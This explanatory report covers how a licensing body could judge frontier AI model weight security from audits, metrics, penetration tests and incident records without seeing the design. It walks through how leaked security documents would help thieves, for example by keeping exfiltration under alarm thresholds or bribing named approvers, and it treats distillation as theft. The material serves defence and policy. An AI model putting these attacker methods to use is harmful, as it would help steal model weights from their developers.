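# Judging AI Model Weight Security from Results Without Seeing the Security Design

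## What a reviewer of weight security has to decide

Model weight security is the protection of trained AI models against theft. The weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Researchers and policy groups have proposed that a government or an industry body should check this protection at the companies building the most advanced systems, usually called frontier models. A reviewer would like to see how the security works, but the documents that explain it would also help a thief. The reviewer could instead leave the design with the developer and judge security by its results, such as audits, measurements, test attacks and records of past incidents. How much a reviewer can learn this way depends first on what the reviewer has to decide.

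### Why a theft cannot be undone

The usual reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. Its first reason for worrying about weights in particular is that a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and many algorithmic improvements. According to reports at the time, GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimates cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

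A developer can't undo the theft of weights the way a company can change a leaked password. The thief has a complete working copy and can make more, and nothing the developer does to its own copy affects the stolen one. The developer also can't monitor how people use the stolen model or cut off those who misuse it. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND based that count on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

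A fine imposed after a model is stolen doesn't undo the theft, which is the main reason to review security before a training run starts. At that point there is nothing to steal yet, so the reviewer is judging a forecast that the security will hold during training, when intermediate copies of the model already accumulate on disks, and then for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### Who has proposed such a check

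No international body licenses frontier training runs or certifies the security of model weights. The most detailed proposals are American. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), looked at how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched four models for AI.

The strictest of the four, SAFE-AI, comes closest to a licence. Congress would give an institute in the Department of Commerce the power to set and enforce security requirements. Developers would register their models and fall into tiers according to the computation used in training, with the top tier starting at 10²⁶ operations. The institute would review and approve each top-tier developer's security plan, then send inspectors to check whether the developer follows it. Government teams would attack the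 developer's systems to test them. The developer would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and supply quarterly figures such as the time it takes to detect an intrusion. Fines would start at $100,000 and pass $10 million for the worst failures. The institute could also halt training for repeated or severe violations until the developer fixed the problem.

The other three models are less demanding for developers. Under one, developers would need a security authorisation to sell to federal agencies, and those with no interest in government business could ignore it. Under another, an industry consortium would certify its own members with the help of outside auditors. The last relies on self-regulation, with government sharing intelligence and expertise. Mitch and colleagues rate the security that the four would achieve as high, medium, medium-low and low respectively, and the burden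 on industry decreases in roughly the same order. They do not recommend one. They think the choice depends mainly on how dangerous one believes AI models are and how far one trusts the market to deal with the danger.

A more recent American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, much as the Department of Energy grades nuclear hazards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Some softer obligations already exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for their models.

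To judge whether a developer's weight security is adequate, a licensing body would have to make two decisions. The first is a policy choice about which thieves the developer must be able to keep out, given what the planned model may be able to do. The second is whether the developer keeps them out, which is a question of fact and the only one of the two that evidence from the developer can settle.

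### Five levels and the attacker behind each

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, provide a common vocabulary for the policy choice. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by increasing resources and skill, and defines each level by the class it should stop. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and each level includes all the security measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
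|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack everyone at random | Multi-factor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | A restricted software interface to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
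| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for most uses, eight independent layers |

Under the definitions, a claim that weights are secure is incomplete unless it says which attackers they are secure against. Developers specify this in different ways. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, xAI claimed protection against a motivated non-state actor. Microsoft aimed to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders from compromising models it rates as high-risk. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also covered state-sponsored programmes, but only those using broad and untargeted techniques. Google DeepMind recommended a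 security level in line with RAND's for each dangerous capability, such as level 2 for a model that gives real help with biological or chemical weapons and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. For its most dangerous category, Meta promised protection against hacking as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That passage names no attacker, so a reviewer would have nothing to test it against.

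The levels are less precise than they look in the table. RAND built them from interviews with about thirty experts, who estimated how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND placed a defence against a method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

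"SL3" in a licence condition could mean either that the developer has put the listed measures in place or that a crime syndicate or a disloyal engineer would probably fail to get the weights. RAND defines it the second way. A developer could implement every listed measure and still lose the weights, and another might protect them well by different means.

For the highest security level, the lists are starting to resemble a rulebook. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, groups its requirements into ten families of controls. They are designed for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The developer would keep its whole research network disconnected from the internet. Within that network, the weights would sit in smaller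 enclaves, each in a single building, with physical limits on how much data can leave. Staff would go through five grades of vetting.

The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, though RAND considered it out of reach in 2024. The draft leaves large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. But it shows that requirements can be public without exposing a particular site's weaknesses, since they describe only what every compliant site must have.

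Attackers' abilities also change, and RAND's scores reflect what each class of attacker could do in 2024. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI systems available in April 2026 had given far more people hacking abilities, including people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. If amateurs can now do some of what only professionals could do before, a developer whose defences have not changed may now rank lower on the scale, and a licence would need to specify which year's criminal capabilities it refers to.

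### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

Stopping a class of attacker means closing every route that this class can use. RAND lists 38 of them, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. They fit into five broader groups:

- Software flaws account for nine, including attacks specific to AI systems. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a media program on an employee's home computer, which lacked an update that had been available for more than two years.
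- Another eleven involve credentials and the systems that check them. In one survey, 57 per cent of employees said they wrote passwords on sticky notes.
- The supply chain accounts for three. Thieves got into the American retailer Target through a contractor that looked after its heating and air conditioning.
- Ten depend on physical access, eavesdropping or other ways into equipment that is supposed to be out of reach. Attackers posing as night cleaners put devices that record keystrokes on computers at a Japanese bank's London office.
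- Five work through people. A stranger might pay an employee to try out a "demo product", and the employee need never know whom he is helping.

Most of these attack routes have been used against real organisations. RAND's experts thought eight of them were likely infeasible for anyone below the level of a state operation, so a developer aiming at SL3 could reasonably leave those aside. It has to defend against the other thirty. Excellent software security does not protect against a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup, so a reviewer needs evidence about each group of routes. Evidence about one group is little help in judging the rest.

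Two of the AI-specific vectors do not require a break-in. One is distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. RAND counts this as stealing the equivalent of the weights, but the defences against it have little in common with locks and access lists.

### Design evidence and outcome evidence

The evidence that a developer could hand over comes in two kinds. Design evidence shows how the security is built. It includes:

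- network diagrams
- system configurations
- detailed descriptions of individual controls
- the code of the interface through which staff use the weights.

Outcome evidence shows how the security performs, or how somebody judged it, without the design. It includes:

- attestations, which are signed statements by the developer or an auditor that stated requirements are met
- control-effectiveness metrics, such as the share of accounts protected by a hardware key
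- results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in within an agreed scope and time
- records of past incidents.

Design evidence is more informative than evidence from results, and RAND's recommendations reflect this. At SL3, RAND recommends that an elite outside team attack the system with full access to the design and code, because people who know how a defence works are better placed to find its holes. That knowledge would also help a thief, so at SL4 RAND recommends that the developer classify important details of its weight security as sensitive and keep staff from discussing them outside secure locations. A regulator that collected security plans from every developer would create one more place from which those details could be stolen. Governments have lost sensitive data before, as when hackers took tens of millions of records from the US government's personnel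 office.

The difficulty is worse for an international reviewer, because the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are states, and some of those states would probably be members. The countries with the best experts to lend the reviewer are also, more or less, the ones best able to exploit what those experts see. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused China-based AI companies of systematically copying American frontier models. The accusation concerned distillation, not the theft of weights, but it suggests that these companies want the capabilities of American models. Chinese developers would be suspicious too. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, so a Chinese developer would have good reason to keep its network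 diagrams away from American inspectors.

### Developer A

In a fictional case, with assumed figures for the company and its model, Developer A applies to an imaginary international licensing body for permission to train a new model. The training run will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for the top tier of SAFE-AI, and the finished weights will take up two terabytes. The company has 1,200 employees, 70 of them in security. That exceeds the 60 it needs to meet RAND's minimum for SL3, which is two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger.

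Developer A claims SL3, which is ambitious by industry standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports reviews that put both companies at or just below that level. Developer A is claiming that its defences would probably defeat a crime syndicate, and would probably also defeat one of its own employees. The claim fails if either part is false. It does not cover intelligence agencies, so a licensing body that worried about them would have to refuse the application or demand more, however good the evidence for SL3.

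In this example, the body has made the policy choice to require SL3 for this run. Developer A provides a signed attestation, a page of metrics, a summary of a penetration test and its incident record. It declines to send the network diagrams, configurations or code, saying it does not know who else would read them. The reviewer has to decide from these documents whether a criminal gang or an angry engineer could steal the two terabytes of weights.

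## What security documents would give an attacker

Whether Developer A is right to withhold its network diagrams, configurations and code depends on how much they would help a thief, and on whether the documents it did send would help much less. The exposure of a piece of evidence is the work it would save an attacker if it leaked from the reviewer. A fact the attacker could find in a job advert, or with an afternoon of probing, adds almost nothing. The same document can therefore have a high exposure to a criminal gang and a low one to an intelligence agency, which could find more of its contents without the leak.

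### An intrusion, stage by stage

In 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave a public talk on how his unit breaks into networks. Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, lists the stages Joyce described: reconnaissance, the first break-in, a lasting foothold, installing tools, moving sideways through the network, and collecting the data. For a theft of weights, these stages amount to researching the target, getting in, moving through the network, reaching the weights, and copying them out.

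Reconnaissance is slow because an outsider has to map the network by probing it, and the target may notice each probe. The Register (2016) reported Joyce's claim that the NSA often knew networks better than the people who had designed and ran them. A leaked network diagram would give a less patient attacker much of that knowledge at once, and descriptions of the controls would show him which alarms to expect. Metrics would help him far less. Suppose each of Developer A's 1,200 employees has one account, and 98 per cent of those accounts need a hardware key to log in. An attacker who saw that figure would learn that stealing passwords is mostly a waste of time and that 24 accounts are exceptions, but not which ones.

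An attacker needs one usable flaw to get in. Configuration files contain software versions and settings, which he can check against lists of known flaws on his own computers, where nobody is watching. In a similar case in early 2024, Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, stole configuration files from several American public bodies and infrastructure operators. The group later used at least one file to exploit a flaw in another agency's network, according to a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) memo described in SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks*. If a penetration test report described an unfixed flaw, the attacker wouldn't need to search for one. A network diagram would help him less, since it shows the possible entry points but not which ones have flaws.

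A network diagram is most valuable to an attacker who is already inside the network. An intruder who compromises a recruiter's laptop doesn't know which of several thousand machines lead towards the weights, and may well get caught while looking. In 2024 the hacking group Salt Typhoon took network diagrams, a map of sites, and administrators' login details from the Army National Guard of one US state. Defense One (2025) quotes DHS's warning that such material could help the group hack other Guard units. Because the group also took login details, the case doesn't show how much the diagrams alone would have helped. A reviewer has no reason to hold login details, so a leak from a reviewer should do less damage than this theft.

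To reach the weights, an attacker has to get past the controls built specially for them. An attacker who has the interface's code can take their time looking for mistakes in it. A control description that names the people who approve copies of the weights would give a gang a short list of people to try to bribe. If nine of Developer A's employees can approve a copy (an assumed number), the gang has nine people to research instead of 1,200. If the gang instead saw a metric showing that every copy had two approvals, it would learn only that it needs to corrupt or deceive two people.

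The last stage is sending two terabytes out of the network without being noticed. Suppose an alarm goes off when a machine sends out more than 50 gigabytes in a day (again an assumed figure). A thief who has read the control description can send 40 gigabytes a day and finish in 50 days. Without it, he has to guess. If he sends 100 gigabytes a day, he sets off the alarm on the first day, and if he sends one gigabyte a day, he needs about five and a half years. He could use a metric such as the average time to detect an intruder to estimate roughly how long he has, but not to work out what sets off the alarm.

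### Which documents matter most, and for how long

The ranking below is a judgement based on these stages, not on measurements of how much time such leaks save real intruders.

| Evidence | Exposure if it leaked today | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| List of unfixed findings | Highest: a tested way in | Days to months, as engineers fix each flaw |
| Configurations and interface code | High: flaws to hunt for in private | Weeks to months, as software changes |
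| Network diagram | High: the route to the weights | Months to years |
| Detailed control descriptions | High for alarms and named staff, medium for the rest | Months to years, less if the developer rotates them |
| Incident records | Medium with causes and methods of detection, low as bare counts | Months, or longer if the cause remains |
| Control-effectiveness metrics | Low: general strong and weak spots | About a quarter |
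| Pass or fail | Low, though a "fail" helps in choosing a target | Until the next repair or review |

How long a stolen document stays useful depends on how easily the developer can change what it describes. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire imagines a householder who protects a path with pits covered in leaves. If the householder fills in some pits and digs new ones between attacks, even a perfect map from the last attack is useless. Developer A could change an alarm threshold in an afternoon and rotate the nine approvers every month. It can't easily move a data centre or rebuild its network, so a stolen diagram of either may stay useful for years.

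An unfixed finding can nevertheless be more useful to an attacker than a diagram. With only the diagram, an attacker still has to find a flaw along the route, write software to exploit it and hope that it works on the real system. The finding records how a skilled tester has already done this. If an elite team needed three weeks to find a route to the weights, a much weaker group could follow the team's notes in a day, and a defence that had been good enough against that group no longer is. Once the developer fixes the flaw, the diagram becomes more useful than the finding. If, hypothetically, Developer A's testers report a route on 1 March and its engineers close it on 1 April, a leak of the finding on 15 March would give an attacker a working route to the weights, but the same leak in May would be less useful than the old diagram.

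A bare "fail" contains no technical detail, but it does affect whether an attack looks worthwhile. A rational thief attacks when

p × V > C

where p is his estimate of the chance of success, V is what the weights are worth to him and C is the cost of trying, including the risk of arrest. Assume that Developer A's weights are worth $200 million to a crime syndicate and that an attempt costs $10 million. The syndicate needs a chance of at least 5 per cent. If it had guessed 3 per cent, it would have left the company alone. When it learns that Developer A has failed a review at SL3, the level meant to stop groups like itself, it might revise the guess to 20 per cent, and the attempt is now worth $40 million on average. Swire makes the same point about a high wall, which attackers can see from far off and judge before deciding whether to try.

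Keeping failures confidential doesn't fully hide them. If the licensing body publishes the names of developers that pass, readers can work out who is missing, and a long delay can also suggest a failure. For a planned training run, the damage is limited because the new weights don't exist yet. But if Developer A keeps its earlier models on the same systems, the "fail" applies to them as well.

### The argument that the design should not matter

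One old objection to worrying about leaked documents is that if a leaked diagram would be enough to defeat Developer A's security, that security was already poor. The argument goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that all the security should come from the key, and that the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge.

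The objection is especially strong at SL3, because a developer claiming that level says it can stop its own disloyal employees. Many of those employees already know the network's layout, and some produced the documents that describe it. Developer A can't consistently claim to withstand a disloyal network engineer and also say that its defences depend on nobody seeing what that engineer sees every day. It can make the weaker claim that a leak would reduce its margin of safety by combining an insider's knowledge with a syndicate's money. A reviewer would do well to ask how large that margin is, because if the developer expects its defences to fail once the design leaks, they depend on keeping it secret.

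But Kerckhoffs's principle is advice on how to build a system, and publishing the design may still help an attacker. Petitcolas writes on his website that designers should treat the method as public while they create it, but that nobody is obliged to publish it. The principle also works best where the remaining secret is small and easy to replace, like a cipher key. A company with 1,200 employees, several buildings and years of accumulated software has no equivalent of the key, and it will always have some flaws it hasn't found yet. Hiding the layout won't remove those flaws, but it may give the company's engineers more time to find them before an attacker does.

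Swire's 2004 model deals directly with publication. Security experts were repeating two contradictory slogans, that there is no security through obscurity and that loose lips sink ships, and he wanted to know when each was right. His answer, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The two together give four cases, here with examples from weight security that are not Swire's own:

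| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a certificate already on the company's website | Open source: a published security standard |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: one site's actual configuration | Information sharing: a new flaw in software that every developer uses |

A published standard such as the SL5 draft gives an attacker little help, since it describes no particular site. Every developer can use it, and outside experts can point out mistakes before anyone builds them in. Developer A's actual configuration belongs in the military corner, because the only defenders who could act on it are the company's own engineers, who already have it. Swire concluded that disclosure tends to help only the attackers when the defenders know each other and a chain of command can order improvements. Both conditions fit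 a single company fairly well.

The second part of the model is about repetition. Secrecy works well against a first attack but badly when attackers can easily probe again and again, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. Anyone on the internet can probe Developer A's login pages, so hiding how they work helps little, and it helps less each year as AI systems make probing easier. Secrecy helps more with the servers that hold the weights if few intruders ever get near them, because almost every attack there is a first attack. Alarms also stay secret longer than barriers, since a burglar can pass a hidden camera without learning that it exists but discovers a pit by falling into it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights Swire's variable L, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack. When L is low, a leaked document may be the only way to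 learn about a defence, so descriptions of monitoring deserve more protection than descriptions of locks.

Swire also gave reviewers a reason to be suspicious when he argued in 2001 that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same. Developer A would save itself some embarrassment by withholding its diagrams even if they were no use to an attacker. It can reasonably withhold configurations, code and unfixed flaws, but it has only a weak security argument for withholding a general account of which parts of a public standard it has adopted.

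### Reviewing bodies as targets and as leaks

Developer A worries about what happens to documents after a reviewer has them. In three cases, organizations in roughly that position were targeted or used as cover for spying, although there is no public evidence that anyone took a facility's security plan in any of them.

The closest match is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical facilities used it to submit their site security plans and assessments of their own vulnerabilities, including problems such as missing training or too few resources. These assessments are similar to lists of penetration-test findings. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a remote-access device in front of the system, installed software for running commands on it, and returned several times over two days. On 19 January, four days before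 the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same product.

That June, CISA (2024) told the facilities it had found no evidence that the intruder had stolen data or got beyond the device. It added that it had encrypted the data and that the intruder couldn't reach the keys. DHS had been less reassuring in an April 2024 notice to Congress, which US Senator Grassley (2025) published with a letter complaining that CISA had not answered his questions. DHS wrote that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence" because the old system gave investigators so little visibility. Investigators had also found copies of the encryption keys stored within the system, though CISA maintained that its architecture hid them from the intruder. Forensic work was still going on in April, so CISA may have had better grounds for confidence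 by June and the plans may well be safe, but the facilities can't be sure.

In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car at a hotel in The Hague, next to the offices of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international inspectorate. The car had equipment in the boot for hacking into wifi networks and an antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running when Dutch intelligence officers stopped them on 13 April, according to the Dutch statement in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The Dutch said the team was still preparing to hack the OPCW, and reported no stolen data.

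In an indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, prosecutors allege that officers of the same service had succeeded in breaking into anti-doping bodies' systems. The officers allegedly released private or medical information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, sometimes after altering the documents. When hacking from Russia didn't get them the passwords they needed, teams allegedly travelled to where the officials were staying and attacked the hotel wifi. A licensing body whose inspectors travel with files would have the same weakness. No court has tested the charges, but the method is simple enough that a reviewer should plan for it.

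In Iraq, the problem came from a member state that was helping with the inspections. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was responsible for disarming Iraq in the 1990s, relied on governments for staff and equipment. The Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed devices to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites reports that American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information gained this way helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

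A more serious allegation followed in March 1999. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a *Washington Post* report that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, so they could listen to Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM reportedly didn't know, and its current and former heads denied any knowledge of such an operation. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but wouldn't comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM.

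The Americans collected military communications in Iraq, not inspection files, so locking up the files would have made no difference. Having people and machines on site gave them the opportunity. A UN panel later recommended using UN employees as inspectors where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Following this advice would be expensive for an AI licensing body, since the people who understand frontier data centres mostly work for the companies or for a few governments.

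### When one archive holds every file

A licensing body would keep documents from every developer, which would make its archive a better target than any single company. SecurityWeek reported that in 2023 and 2024 Salt Typhoon collected 1,462 configuration files from about 70 American government and infrastructure bodies in 12 sectors. When the group broke into one state's National Guard network, it also obtained data exchanged with the Guard's networks in every other state and at least four territories.

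Suppose ten developers each send the body a file, and the archive has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year (both figures assumed). The average loss would be 0.2 files a year whether the files were in the archive or in ten separate stores, each with an independent 2 per cent risk. Separate stores would have an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one file in a year but practically no chance of losing all ten, while the archive would have a 2 per cent chance of losing all ten at once. The archive's risk is also likely to be higher than 2 per cent, because a thief will put more effort into a store that holds ten files, and it comes on top of the risk to the developers' own copies.

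Pooling also makes documents that are harmless on their own useful to an attacker. One company's detection time is of little use to a syndicate, but with ten companies' times it could rank its targets. Documents about a single company can be combined too. If Developer A's incident record showed that its last intruder came in through a contractor's account (an assumed detail), a reader who also had the page of metrics might guess that contractors hold many of the 24 accounts without hardware keys, something neither document shows. To catch such combinations, a reviewer has to consider each new request together with everything already on file.

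People remember some of the pooled knowledge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who review several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, though they expect that safeguards from other industries can contain the risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access to models in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, including accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work is over. Their study excluded government regulators, but a regulator's staff can also lose a laptop or keep an old account.

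Archives also tend to keep documents after they stop being useful. CISA's system was still online in January 2024, holding material submitted between June 2007 and July 2023. The agency can't have learned much about a plant's security in 2024 from a 2007 plan, but an attacker could still have used the plan if the fences and gates it described hadn't moved. A licensing body could reduce the risk by deleting each file after its decision, but it could then no longer compare a developer's new plan with its old one.

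## How far a piece of evidence should move a reviewer

Every document a reviewer collects can leak, so it is only worth asking for if it could change the decision. Forensic scientists have a standard way to judge how much a piece of evidence should change somebody's mind. They compare how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

### The claim

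The claim here is that a developer would stop attackers of class k, where k is one of RAND's five classes. "Would stop" is vague without a probability and a time period. For example, Developer A's claim to SL3 might mean that the chance of a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee getting the weights over the next two years is below 5 per cent (an assumed figure).

That 5 per cent is part of the claim and is separate from the reviewer's confidence that the claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose forecasts of sun are right 19 times out of 20. They add that a developer can trade one number for the other, since it's easier to be confident of a weaker claim. A reviewer should therefore settle the claim's wording before reading the evidence.

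### The ratio and the odds rule

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence e for a claim c is

P(e if c is true) / P(e if c is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable whether or not the system is secure, so it should change nothing. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for reforming how engineers argue that a system is safe, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace the idea to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They recommend it partly because people find it easier to estimate how probable a test result is if a system is secure than how probable it is that the system is secure given the result.

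To use the ratio, the reviewer needs a starting probability, or prior, and has to write it as odds. A probability of 40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before opening Developer A's file, the reviewer in this example gives it a 40 per cent chance of meeting level 3 and a 10 per cent chance of stopping a leading state's operation. The first figure is low for a company that claims to meet level 3 because, by Faisal's account, even OpenAI and Anthropic may fall just short of it. A real reviewer would base the starting figures on the record of similar companies. The developer's own file should not influence them, because the reviewer would then be counting it twice.

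Suppose 80 per cent of developers who meet level 3 pass a test, and 20 per cent of those who don't meet it also pass. A pass then has a ratio of 4 (80 divided by 20). It raises the odds that Developer A meets level 3 from 2:3 to 8:3, which takes the probability from 40 to 73 per cent. The table compares this test with an easier and a harder one (all pass rates are assumed).

| Test | Passes if the claim is true | Passes if it is false | Ratio for a pass | Developer A after a pass | Developer A after a fail |
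|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 44% | 14% |
| Middling | 80% | 20% | 4 | 73% | 14% |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 6 | 80% | 23% |

Nearly every good developer passes the easy test, but so do most weak ones, so the reviewer would probably see a pass from either kind. Passing the hard test is better evidence for approval, even though four in ten good developers fail it. Easy tests are still useful because a developer who fails one probably has serious problems.

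The ratio also depends on which attacker the claim is about. By assumption, 10 per cent of companies like Developer A would stop a leading state, another 30 per cent would stop only the attackers at level 3, and 60 per cent would stop neither. If the first two groups pass the middling test 80 per cent of the time and the third passes 20 per cent of the time, then 40 per cent of the companies that couldn't stop a state would still pass. The ratio for the claim about states is therefore only 2, and a pass raises the probability from 10 to 18 per cent. Even perfect proof that Developer A meets level 3 would raise it only to 25 per cent, because only a quarter of the companies that meet level 3 could also stop a state. To raise it further, the reviewer needs evidence that distinguishes those companies from the rest of level 3.

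### Why evidence is often weaker than it looks

These calculations assume that the reviewer sees the only test that was run, that it covered everything, that it was recent, and that no other document reports the same test. In a real application, at least one of these assumptions is usually false.

The developer chooses what to show. Suppose Developer A hires three teams to run the middling test and sends only the best result. If the three results are independent, a good developer gets at least one pass 99 per cent of the time and a weak one 49 per cent of the time, so the ratio drops from 4 to about 2, even though Developer A has told no lies. The reviewer can prevent this by agreeing beforehand which tests will count and asking for all the results. Withholding something can also be evidence, but only if good developers would usually send it. Developer A's refusal to send its network diagrams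 should hardly affect the odds, because secure and insecure companies both have reasons to refuse.

Research on security has the same problem. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a 2024 review of 18 studies on which security measures work, includes studies of multi-factor login that used Microsoft's and Google's own data. It warns that a vendor is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product doesn't work.

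Evidence can also leave out some of the routes to the weights. Suppose the middling test covers only the network, and half of all weak developers have a sound network but staff who would take a bribe. That half passes as often as the good developers do, so the pass rate among all weak developers rises to 50 per cent and the ratio falls to 1.6. A network test that every good network passed and every bad one failed would raise the ratio only to 2. Repeating that test would add nothing, because only evidence about the staff can raise the ratio further.

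A claim that covers many routes is also hard to establish because every part has to hold. Barrett and colleagues examined a small piece of a safety argument with seven parts and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent in each. RAND's 38 attack vectors fit into five broad groups. If those groups were independent, a reviewer would need to be about 98 per cent sure of each to be 90 per cent sure of all five. The real requirement is probably somewhat lower, because a company that is careful about its software tends to be careful about its buildings too.

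Evidence can become outdated when the system it describes changes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that judges whether a piece of software has passed its tests. Engineers checked the tool thoroughly against the previous version of the software, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The old check provides no information about the requirements that changed. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, although the check looks like strong evidence, it is worth nothing without more detail.

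If there is an even chance that Developer A has changed so much since a year-old test that the result is irrelevant to its present security, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9. Criminals may also have improved in that year, which would weaken the result even if the company had changed nothing. The problem is worse when the reviewer is deciding on a licence, because the decision depends on security during a training run that hasn't started.

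The last problem is double counting. Suppose Developer A's page of metrics and its signed attestation each have a ratio of 3. If the two were independent, the reviewer could multiply the ratios to get 9, which would raise the probability that the company is secure from 40 to 86 per cent. But if the auditor who signed the attestation only read the access logs that produced the metrics, an error in the logs would affect both documents. The reviewer should then estimate how probable the attestation is for a secure company and for an insecure one, given that the metrics already look good. If those probabilities are 95 and 80 per cent, the attestation has a ratio of about 1.2, and the two documents together raise the probability to only 70 per cent.

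News reports can mislead in the same way. Faisal's article and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) both relay one *Financial Times* story, so anyone who has read the first learns very little about either company's security from the second.

Together, these problems make a pass weaker evidence. If Developer A shows only the best of three network tests, and half of weak developers are weak somewhere other than the network, the original ratio of 4 falls to 1.3. A pass then raises the reviewer's probability from 40 per cent to only 47 per cent.

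### When to approve

The reviewer can make two mistakes. Approving a developer that would not stop the attackers has a cost C, and refusing one that would has a cost R. If P is the probability that the claim is true, approval has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C and refusal has an expected cost of P × R. Approval is the cheaper choice when

P > C / (C + R)

Doctors have used the same reasoning since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach, in which the threshold for treatment depends on the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one.

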